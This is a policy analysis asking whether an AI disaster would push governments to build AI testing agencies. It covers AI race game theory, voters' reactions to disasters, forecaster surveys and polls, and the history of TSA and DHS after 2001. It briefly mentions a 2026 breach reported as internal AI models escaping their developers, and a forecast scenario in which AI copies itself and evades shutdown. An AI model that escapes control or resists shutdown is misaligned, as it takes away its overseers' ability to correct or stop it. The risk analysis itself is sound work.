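In 2026, supporters of a halt to frontier AI development tried to compare possible warnings more systematically, in the same analysis that described a pandemic leaving society too busy to respond. They listed eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

- Likely: the event is plausible given what people now know.
- Timely: it happens before the chance of effective prevention has passed.
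- Visceral: people notice it and it makes an impression.
- Sudden: people experience it as a single moment, and don't get used to it gradually.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what the audience had thought plausible.
- Attribution: people believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Backlash: people turn against further AI development instead of demanding more of it.
- Response availability: a workable policy exists, with well-placed people behind it.

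They then graded several classes of event as pass, fail or uncertain on each of the first seven conditions. They left out the eighth because it depends little on the kind of event. The table gives the main considerations behind the grades.

| Event | In its favour as a warning | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | AI's role is hard to prove, and governments would want AI to help fight the disease |
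| AI in military command and control | Already in wide use | Secrecy, gradual adoption and obvious military benefits |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Extremely visceral | People get used to each step, and may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Much better drone software | Could alarm security officials fairly early | Looks like ordinary progress and encourages more investment |
| AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure | Likely, widely felt, and AI use may be detectable | People are used to cyberattacks, and may want AI defences or blame a foreign enemy |

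Disruption to daily life seems to draw more attention to a cyberattack than technical sophistication does. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in a sophisticated attack that made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline compromised the company's billing systems but not the pipeline's control systems. The company suspended operations, drivers in the American Southeast queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. An AI incident could therefore frighten experts and still go unnoticed by nearly everyone else.

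The analysis concludes that no warning shot may well bring an appropriate response. Its grades are the judgement of people who favour a halt, and they did not check whether the same conditions would have predicted the response to past disasters. They also suggest that several warnings and imperfect policies might together achieve what no single event does, but leave open whether there is enough time for that to happen.

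For capacity building, the backlash condition is probably too strict. If hackers used AI to shut down a power grid and Congress paid for AI-assisted defence, supporters of a halt would count the warning shot as a failure. But some of the money might go to government engineers who understand frontier models. The military cases also look better by this standard, because a defence ministry that sees what AI can do has good reason to recruit experts. The danger is that it recruits them to use the technology rather than to judge whether it is safe.

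### Whether a warning would slow a race

A government that thinks it is in a race may not want a body with the power to hold back its own companies. Many people who hope for a warning shot expect a shared danger to change this by giving even the United States and China a reason to slow down. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) made this argument with a formal model of two rivals choosing between restraint and acceleration. When the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first, mutual restraint becomes stable in their model, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it alone.

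Chernobyl is the usual precedent. The Option Space, a newsletter, recounts that the Soviet Union and Western states agreed on two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the disaster, during the Cold War. It attributes the speed partly to fallout that crossed borders and partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had technical experts and treaty lawyers and included the Soviet Union as a member. The newsletter's cases were chosen partly because people often cite them, so they don't show how often disasters lead to treaties. But they suggest that an agreement comes much faster when an institution already exists to draft it.

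Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning by itself would change little. The model has two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other becomes the follower. Deployment costs I. A safe system is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The probability that the system is safe is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

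Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because the leader's mistake ruins the follower too. This loss cancels out when a state compares leading with following, so leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D.

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a safe system is worth $15 trillion to the leader and nothing to the follower, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If a catastrophe would cost each state $10 trillion, the leader can expect to gain $1.5 trillion and the follower to lose $5 trillion. Suppose that after a warning shot, both states believe a catastrophe would cost each of them $20 trillion. The leader can then expect to lose $3.5 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so leading is still better than following by $6.5 trillion, exactly as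 before. Tan calls the range in which a state deploys even though it expects a loss the "suicide region", and this range widens as the cost of a catastrophe rises.

A warning can even speed up the race if each state believes it is the more careful one, a belief that an accident in a rival's laboratory could easily encourage. Each state then expects a less safe system if its rival leads, so the advantage of leading grows by D multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If a state puts its own chance of success at 50 per cent and its rival's at 45 per cent, this adds $0.5 trillion when D is $10 trillion. When D is $20 trillion, it adds $1 trillion, which covers the full cost of deployment, so the state would go first for almost any prize.

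Tan discusses three ways to change the result:

- Liability: the leader posts a large deposit and forfeits it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. This cost falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel. Matching the interests of both states would take a deposit of 2D, or $20 trillion before the warning in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post this much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage haste.
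- Sharing the prize: a treaty guarantees the follower part of the gains. In the same example, the share would have to be about 45 per cent.
- Monitoring: each state can see how close the other is. This calms the race while both are far from the finish, but a state that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

On this account, a warning shot matters only if it is severe enough to make governments adopt such measures.

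The result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If a state believes its rival will hold back as long as it does, the alternative to leading is that nobody deploys, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out when the state compares its options. After the warning in the example, it would be choosing between an expected loss of $3.5 trillion and no loss. This assumption is the main difference from the RAND model, which covers the choice before a race has begun. Even in that model, mutual acceleration can remain stable alongside mutual restraint, so each side needs some reason to trust the other. A warning would therefore help most while leaders still think their rival can be persuaded to stop.

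Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe would harm both states equally. The cancellation still holds with more than two countries, but Tan leaves the case of unequal losses to later work. If second place were worth having, as it is in most industries, the pressure to go first would be weaker.

Tan also treats warnings narrowly, as events that raise D, the cost of a catastrophe. A frightening incident might also lower π, the chance that a system is safe. In the example, a fall in π from 50 to 20 per cent wouldn't stop the race, but a fall to 5 per cent would, because the expected prize of $0.75 trillion would be less than the cost of deployment. As support for the model, Tan cites the fact that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster. But officials would have behaved the same way if they didn't believe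 the experts.

The model covers when states deploy AI and does not include government agencies. Two governments could refuse to slow down and still hire hundreds of people to test models, since each gains from knowing whether its own system works safely. Race pressure would probably affect what those people could do. A racing government has good reason to pay for security, evaluation and intelligence on its rival, but much less reason to let an inspector delay a release. Tan's remedies would also require capacity, since a government that adopted them after a warning would still have to find and train people to issue the safety certificates and verify what the other side is building.

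## What surveys, forecasts and elections show about demand for preparation

Elected politicians decide whether an AI testing body gets money, and they want to be re-elected. If voters reward them for preparing, an incident could easily lead to lasting capacity. If voters mostly reward help for victims, or want somebody punished, politicians have less reason to pay for engineers whose work few people will notice. AI has caused too few disasters to test this directly, so the best evidence from actual votes comes from natural disasters.

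### What voters reward after a disaster

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They found that the president's party did better in counties that had received more relief spending, which pays for damage already done. They found no such gain from preparedness spending, which pays for protection against the next disaster.

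Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. A president who moves money from preparedness to relief may therefore gain votes while leaving the country worse off. They conclude that this leads governments to underinvest in preparedness.

The $15 figure doesn't apply to AI, because nobody has decades of data on AI accidents to calculate one from. The voting result is more likely to apply, because an AI testing team is even harder for voters to see than a flood wall, and its greatest success would be the absence of an accident.

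The study has limits, though. A flood wall protects one area, so a comparison of counties can detect whether voters there are grateful for it. A national testing centre protects everyone, and the comparison would miss gratitude that was equal everywhere. Preparedness budgets were also much smaller than relief budgets, which makes any effect on votes harder to detect. The warning-shot claim also requires that people who have just lived through a disaster want more preparation than they did before. The study did not measure this, only how voters rewarded money already spent.

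Voters look more competent in later research. *Make It Rain* (Gasper and Reeves 2011) studied elections for governor and president between 1970 and 2006. It found that voters punished both governors and presidents for severe weather damage, whereas Healy and Malhotra had found no evidence that damage by itself cost presidents votes. But voters responded much more strongly to how officials handled the disaster. When a president refused a governor's request for federal aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Voters could apparently tell bad weather from a bad response, and knew roughly whose job the response was, but they were still judging help that came after the event rather than preparation for it.

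Voters may also not be "myopic". *Learning about voter rationality*, a theoretical paper by Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, shows that disasters can affect elections even if voters are rational, because a disaster gives them new information about the people in office. Voters can easily observe relief, but they may not learn whether preparedness money was well spent until the next disaster. If this is right, politicians have much the same incentive to favor relief over preparedness, even though voters aren't being foolish. The main exception is a politician who expects a disaster before the next election, since it would expose a lack of preparation. Officials therefore have a selfish reason to build AI capacity now if they expect trouble soon, but not if they expect it in fifteen years.

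### What would change forecasters' minds

An incident could also influence governments through the experts who advise them, even if voters soon lost interest. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

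*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

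The participants also forecast how likely various events were by 2030 and how they would judge the risk if each one happened. The table gives the median answers for the events closest to a warning shot and for one possible government response.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
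| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second much worse (10-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| The same two disasters (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 0.10% | 80% | 21% |

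After a single AI disaster that killed more than 10,000 people, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. A second, larger disaster within three years would still leave that estimate at little more than 1 per cent. In this two-disaster case, the first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second had to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage.

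These numbers are weaker evidence about government capacity than they seem, because the participants were forecasting extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still want governments to employ hundreds of engineers after AI causes 10,000 deaths. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should bring the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. Sceptics also tended to believe that society would respond well if AI began to harm people. Some of them may have barely changed their forecasts because they already expected governments to build capacity quickly after a warning shot.

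The answers were also unstable. When participants spent an hour on the two-disaster question instead of ten minutes, the sceptics' median rose fourfold. The concerned group's median fell from 37 to 17 per cent, so an event that had raised their worry now lowered it. Perhaps some of them had concluded that such disasters would force governments to act. But the group had 11 people, with answers ranging from 6 to 90 per cent, so its median can easily shift.

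People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates. Yet six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. A real incident might likewise affect people more than an imagined one.

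Even without any deaths, a finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would raise the sceptics' median to 1 per cent, nearly as much as two mass-casualty disasters would. Rosenberg and colleagues note that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations. Government testing bodies can produce such demonstrations, so building some capacity beforehand might create demand for more.

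However, who announced the result would matter. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. The median sceptic would not change their estimate of the risk at all if leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue their developers' aims, halved theirs. Advisers drawn from the two groups could therefore keep disagreeing after an incident that both had watched closely.

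Both groups gave a 5 per cent chance that at least 15 per cent of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030.

### Public opinion after July 2026

The Hugging Face breach became public on 16 July 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI acknowledged its part days later, and pollsters then found widespread worry about AI.

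*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

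Most Republicans, like most Democrats, put AI safety ahead of innovation in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Overall, 76 per cent chose safety and 12 per cent chose innovation, with a margin of error of 4 points. Among Democrats, 80 per cent chose safety, compared with 73 per cent of Republicans. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most wanted new regulations and thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

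These polls show that demand for regulation was high after the breach, but not that the breach raised it. Measuring a change would require asking comparable samples the same question before and after July. Comparing different polls isn't enough. Three weeks before the AP-NORC results appeared, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The gap of about 14 points between the two results could come from wording or sampling, and it is large enough to hide an incident's effect or be mistaken for one.

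Even a clean comparison over time could mislead, because other AI news may also have shifted opinion. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe nationwide protests against data centres in July, and by the time of the AP-NORC story, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of reading about an incident. Researchers would show a random half of the participants an account of the breach and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between compensating victims, prosecuting the company and hiring government testers. The experiment would probably not measure the effect of living through months of coverage.

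Asking people to divide a budget would also make them choose between options, which the polls mostly did not do. Someone who wants AI kept under human control might want a ban, a lawsuit or a team of government evaluators. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control, and a Minnesota truck driver told reporters his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Politicians could address that concern without hiring anyone who can test a frontier model.

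Public concern had not led to much funding for testing by early November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Congress can take longer than four months to change a budget, so the small budget doesn't prove that the concern had no effect.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Estimates of how much AI mattered in the midterms depend on which question pollsters asked. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1 per cent of voters in his post-election survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NBC's exit polls found that voters were most concerned with economic issues (Knox 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

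Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Both results can be right, because people may care about several issues at once and a question about the main reason for a vote records only one. Data centres are also only part of what people mean by AI, and voters can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without thinking about rogue models.

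Local ballot measures provide stronger evidence than polls because people cast real votes. According to Mills, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 such contests. Opposition was probably already well organised in these places, so the results can't represent the whole country. They are consistent with the argument that restrictions are politically easier than spending.

It is harder to tell whether the issue changed who won seats. Large majorities of voters, both nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having a data centre built in their community. Most opponents backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Ohio, CBS News found that voters who opposed local data centres voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat. But Brown also led among voters who rated the economy badly,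 and an exit poll can't show which concern won him votes or whether these voters would have supported him anyway.

The demand Buchanan found was for punishment. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and was less and less in their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Because this grievance is broad and not a reaction to July's breach, it could last longer than attention to a single event usually does.

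A politician could conclude from these results that opposing data centres is popular and that attacking AI companies probably is too. It is much less clear whether hiring government evaluators would win votes, because the local measures were only about data centres.

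## The agencies built after 11 September 2001

Americans have rarely demanded protection more strongly than in late 2001, after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning. Few people disputed who was responsible, and Congress was ready to pass laws and set up agencies. The period is therefore a good test of whether money and legal authority produce competent staff. In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over the screening of airline passengers and their bags. A year later it created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which absorbed TSA and 21 other agencies.

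### From the attacks to a department

President Bush did not want a new department at first. In October 2001 he set up a White House office of about fifty professionals under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, to coordinate the existing agencies. The sociologist Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, considers this the most promising of the government's options, because it could have started quickly and left working agencies in place. But Ridge needed the president's support against the FBI, the CIA and the budget office, and Bush gave him little. Even attacks of this scale did not guarantee money for specialists. A month afterwards, the FBI asked for $1.5 billion and 2,024 new positions for counterterrorism, and the White House cut the request to $531 million.

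Many members of Congress preferred a department, which, unlike a presidential aide, would answer to their committees. A commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had recommended one before the attacks, so a proposal was ready, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Bush resisted until the summer of 2002, then sent Congress a plan for a larger department than its supporters had proposed. He signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks.

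DHS opened in March 2003 with an estimated 170,000 employees. Its 22 agencies included the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). GAO had put the department on its high-risk list that January. *Homeland Security* (2007), a GAO statement to Congress, explains that combining so many agencies would be enormously difficult, that several of them brought serious management problems, and that failure could endanger the country. Perrow treats the listing as a sign of poor performance, but it was a forecast of trouble, because DHS had not yet opened.

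Before DHS existed, GAO had found that a large organisation can need five to seven years to transform itself successfully, even when the task is easier than the one DHS faced. By that estimate, DHS should have become a single working department between 2008 and 2010.

### Two decades of audits

In February 2007, almost four years after DHS opened, GAO kept it on its high-risk list. DHS had plans for combining individual functions, such as purchasing, but no overall strategy with goals, a timetable and a team to carry it out. Auditors had never given DHS a clean opinion on its accounts, and they reported ten material weaknesses in its financial controls. GAO staff had trouble getting documents and interviews from the department. In May, David Walker, the head of GAO, told the Senate that DHS still had no final plan for correcting its problems, although most other programmes on the list had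 one by then (Walker 2007, *Homeland Security*).

GAO's September 2011 review, for the tenth anniversary of the attacks, was more positive. It found that DHS had put key security operations in place and met important goals in many areas, but still had gaps in its operations and weaknesses in its management. In 2013 GAO concluded that DHS had made considerable progress in becoming one department, and narrowed the high-risk designation to the management of acquisition, information technology, finance and personnel. That year is the closest thing to an official date for the merger's success. It was ten years after DHS opened, three years past the top of GAO's range.

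To leave the list altogether, an agency must satisfy GAO on five criteria:

- Leadership commitment: senior officials support the reforms and keep supporting them.
- Capacity: the agency has the people and other resources to fix the problem.
- Action plan: the agency has identified root causes and solutions, and set milestones.
- Monitoring: the agency checks whether its solutions are working.
- Demonstrated progress: the solutions have produced results.

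GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2021) reported that, after eighteen years, DHS had met the criteria for leadership, planning and monitoring but had only partly met those for capacity and progress. The department still could not show that it had enough of the right people to carry out its plan. It had no staffing plans for the employees who support its large purchases and had not clearly defined which acquisition posts were critical for oversight. It had yet to fully address 12 of the 30 outcomes that GAO used to measure its progress.

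By March 2025, GAO's original concern had narrowed to information technology and financial management, according to *Department of Homeland Security* (Currie, 2025). DHS had received clean opinions on its accounts for 12 years in a row but had never received one on its financial controls. It aimed to show two consecutive years without a material weakness by November 2029. GAO also had 459 recommendations to DHS still open, but this number makes the department look worse than it was. DHS had carried out 84 per cent of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70 per cent across the government.

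Some of this progress may not last. In October 2025 DHS dissolved a key office for overseeing acquisitions, and some of its programmes lost up to 20 per cent of their staff, according to GAO findings republished in HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions*. HSToday's *DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations Across Disaster Response, Cybersecurity, and Border Security* lists 39 priority GAO recommendations for DHS that were outstanding in July 2026.

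### What Hurricane Katrina showed

Most of these audits concern management, and a department with poor accounts may still respond well to an emergency. DHS faced its first major test in August 2005, when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. FEMA had by then been part of the department for two and a half years. Perrow calls the response to Katrina, and to Hurricane Rita a few weeks later, unprepared and fractured.

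Several people had predicted something like this. James Witt, a former head of FEMA, opposed moving the agency into DHS. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warned that a merged FEMA might become very good at preparing for terrorism but worse at handling natural disasters. The chairman of the House committee drafting the bill tried to keep natural disasters as FEMA's main job, but the White House objected.

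Perrow finds it plausible that the merger, the resulting emphasis on terrorism and the administration's neglect of natural disasters caused much of the failure. Other critics pointed to inexperienced political appointees at FEMA. One storm can't show how much each of these mattered, and an independent FEMA under the same appointees might have done just as badly.

The Coast Guard moved into DHS at the same time as FEMA and faced the same storm, but it performed very well, rescuing nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper report cited by the legal scholar Cuéllar (2007) in *Running Aground*. The merger therefore did not ruin every agency's performance. The Coast Guard had brought its own boats, aircraft and crews, and rescuing people was already part of those crews' job. FEMA depends much more on getting other agencies to act, and a reorganisation probably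 disrupts that kind of work more.

Cuéllar's main concern is the work that the Coast Guard gave up. Its boats and aircraft spent 64 per cent fewer hours on environmental protection than before the attacks, and 43 per cent fewer on enforcing marine safety. The Coast Guard was reporting these declines while it was still moving into DHS, so the attacks and the new duties that followed probably explain most of them. A government can thus move experienced staff to a new danger within months, but the problems they used to work on get less attention.

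### 56,000 screeners in about a year

TSA is a better test of how quickly a government can build an agency from almost nothing. The law that created it, which Bush signed on 19 November 2001, required federal employees to take over passenger screening at every commercial airport within a year and baggage screening by the end of 2002. TSA began with 12 employees. By 31 December 2002 it had hired 56,267 screeners for about 433 airports, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005). In the busiest weeks of that autumn, TSA and its contractors hired about 5,000 people a week. The effort was a success in terms of headcount and deadlines.

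TSA managed it by borrowing executives from private companies and other parts of government, and by paying a contractor, NCS Pearson, to recruit. It asked for bids in January 2002, before it knew how many screeners it needed, and told bidders to assume 28,000 to 50,000 or more. Pearson offered to hire 30,000 over 32 weeks for $104 million. It planned to use its existing offices and expected to need only about 35,000 applicants.

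Within a month of awarding the contract, TSA decided that applicants should have an assessment centre within two hours' drive of their local airport. It told Pearson to open about 150 temporary centres, apparently without working out what they would cost, and did not supply a schedule of airports until June. Pearson eventually assessed more than nine times as many people as it had planned, in less than half the time. TSA settled the bill at $741 million, or roughly $13,000 for each screener hired, compared with about $3,500 under the original bid. Federal contract auditors found $298 million of expenses without adequate documentation. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that TSA had generally based its decisions on legal deadlines rather than on detailed requirements or cost analyses.

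A government that fears another attack might reasonably accept the waste. The problems with vetting were harder to excuse, because screeners were supposed to keep dangerous people off aircraft. *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2004) found that TSA let some screeners start work before their criminal record checks were complete. More than 500 boxes of paperwork went unprocessed for months, and at the end of May 2003, over half of the screeners still had at least one check outstanding. TSA, its contractors and the government's personnel office could not agree on how many screeners there were.

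TSA fixed much of this quickly once Congress intervened. In June 2003 a House subcommittee ordered it to clear the backlog by 1 October. TSA reorganised its security office, added staff and largely cleared the backlog in time. Some of the damage from rushed hiring can therefore be repaired within a year. However, the available evidence suggests that fifteen years later TSA had still not made its screeners good at finding weapons.

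That evidence comes from covert tests, in which investigators pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. In 2015 the DHS inspector general's staff ran such tests at eight airports. John Roth, then the inspector general, told a House committee that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and that the equipment, the procedures and the screeners had all failed at times (Roth 2015, *TSA*). He could not give numbers in public because they were classified, but officials had already told ABC News that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). ABC described the testers as expert "Red Teams", which would make the failures easier to excuse, but Roth testified that they were auditors with no special knowledge or training.

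Inspectors tested checkpoints again in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported failures in more than half of the tests, and their source put the failure rate at about 80 per cent. The public summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) gives no rate but confirms weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures.

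Baggage screening followed a similar pattern. Roth testified that TSA's screening of checked bags did not improve between 2009 and 2014, although the agency invested more than $550 million over that period. Inspectors were still finding weaknesses in 2022, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit of checkpoints, in which investigators questioned whether TSA's machines could detect threats in footwear well enough to justify a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on.

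The failure rates need some caution because they come from leaks, the 2015 figure rests on only 70 attempts, and the public doesn't know how hard the tests were in either year. The fall from 96 to about 80 per cent might mean that TSA improved or that the tests got easier. The tests also don't measure how many attackers the checkpoints deter, and they can't show that federal hiring was the mistake, because Roth's team included airports with private screeners and got much the same results.

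Even so, TSA was not doing its job reliably if untrained auditors could get mock weapons past it most of the time. In June 2015, nearly 14 years after Congress created the agency, Roth (2015) was still "deeply concerned" about whether it could carry out its mission.

### Why competence took so long

The merger itself caused some of the delay at DHS. After Congress passed the law, Bush gave the department about four months to open. Its headquarters was in the basement of a Navy building, and some offices had no phones for weeks. According to Perrow, the department inherited 650 separate computer systems. Officials advertised a budget of $40 billion, but about a third went to other parts of government, such as the Pentagon. Five of the incoming agencies brought $19 billion of the remaining $27 billion with them, so DHS had at most $8 billion in new money, and probably much less.

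DHS also had trouble recruiting good people. The administration announced that 795 employees of the FBI's cybersecurity office would move to DHS, but most chose to stay at the FBI, which had higher status and steadier funding, and only 22 joined the new department. More than 15 people declined to apply for the top job in the DHS intelligence unit. A new AI office could easily have the same problem, since the people it most needs would have other offers and could wait to see whether it became a good place to work.

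Congress added to the burden by overseeing DHS through too many committees. Before the attacks, an official commission on terrorism had counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some responsibility for the subject. It recommended that each house give the job to one powerful committee, but the existing chairs were unwilling to give up their authority. Ridge, the first secretary of DHS, said that he and his top assistants testified 160 times in the department's first year. DHS staff also gave more than 1,300 briefings, each taking a day or two to prepare.

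Perrow thinks some of this oversight was useful. A committee can reveal that an agency lacks money or has abused its powers, which the agency may be unable or unwilling to reveal itself. Much of what outsiders know about the failures at DHS comes from GAO and the inspector general, whose inquiries also took up officials' time. An AI testing body would need similar scrutiny, but one committee could provide most of it.

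Another explanation is that politicians designed DHS mainly for purposes other than security. Bush first opposed creating a department, then proposed one far larger than anybody else had suggested. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue that he did this partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress, but more because he saw a chance to advance domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. He promised that the reorganisation would need no extra money, so agencies with new security duties had to take staff and funds from their older work, including environmental and safety regulation that his administration was less keen on. They conclude that the merger also damaged security.

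Cohen and colleagues' evidence about Bush's motives is indirect. They point out that the White House pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides saw security risks, and that it considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They say these choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' older duties. They leave it to historians to settle how far Bush and his advisers planned this.

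Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official whom Perrow quotes, had a simpler explanation. He said Congress was going to create a department anyway, and Bush didn't want the law to carry the name of Joseph Lieberman, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate in 2000. A president in that position might propose something large and cheap without any deeper plan.

Perrow puts more of the blame on Congress, which chose a structure that left its committees with much of their power. Congress also handed out money with little regard for risk. One grant programme divided 40 per cent of its funds equally among the states, and the administration distributed the rest by population. Wyoming received $61 per person and California $14. The police chief of Douglas, Wyoming, a town of 5,238 people, bought a $50,000 command vehicle. After a serious AI incident, members of Congress would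 probably also want testing centres in their own states, even where qualified staff were not available locally.

These accounts fit Moe and Zegart's view that political bargaining weakens agencies, but they also bear on whether panic can produce a better design. Cohen and colleagues think the crisis reduced the usual influence of organised interests. With DHS, the president used that freedom for purposes other than better design, and Congress still spent months bargaining. TSA is the better example for optimists. Congress passed the law creating it within ten weeks, and gave the agency one urgent task and a deadline. TSA's later troubles seem to have come more from haste and the difficulty of the work than from a compromised structure.

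### How far the comparison applies to AI

The two agencies reached each stage at quite different speeds.

| Stage | TSA: time after the attacks | DHS: time after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 10 weeks | 14 months |
| Staff in place | Under 16 months, when TSA had hired its screeners | About 18 months, when DHS opened with staff from existing agencies |
| Main early problem largely fixed | About 2 years, when TSA cleared most overdue background checks | More than 11 years, when GAO narrowed its concern |
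| Evidence of performance | Screeners still failed most covert tests after 16 years | Mixed after 4 years, when the Coast Guard did well in Katrina and FEMA did badly |

GAO's estimate of five to seven years is for large organisations that are changing their structure, so it doesn't apply to a small AI testing centre, which could grow from fifty people to three hundred without combining 22 payrolls. It would apply if a government responded to an AI incident by merging CAISI with teams from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Politicians may find such a merger tempting because it is visible and appears to cost little. Perrow argues that the government could have made all of its early improvements in border and airline security without reorganising.

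High-risk status is also a poor measure of whether an agency can do its job. Coast Guard crews rescued tens of thousands of people while their parent department, DHS, could not produce clean accounts. A division that DHS took over from the Justice Department was running about 300 emergency exercises a year, which Perrow, a critic of DHS, describes as high quality. But these units had learned their work before the merger.

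TSA resembles a new AI body more closely, though an AI body would be harder to build in some ways. About 1.7 million people applied to be airport screeners, and TSA could train suitable applicants without requiring years of experience. Far fewer people can test a frontier model. Vetting might also take longer if the staff needed top-secret clearances. The official schedule in 2002 allowed 75 days for the check that most screeners received and 120 days for the investigation required for that clearance. The screeners' task also changed fairly slowly, whereas an AI evaluator may have to learn how to test a new kind of system every few months.

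An AI body would, however, need hundreds of people rather than tens of thousands. Unlike TSA, which had to protect 433 airports, it could be useful before it was fully staffed, because even six good evaluators can learn something important about a model. Some other public bodies have become useful after a crisis much faster than TSA did.

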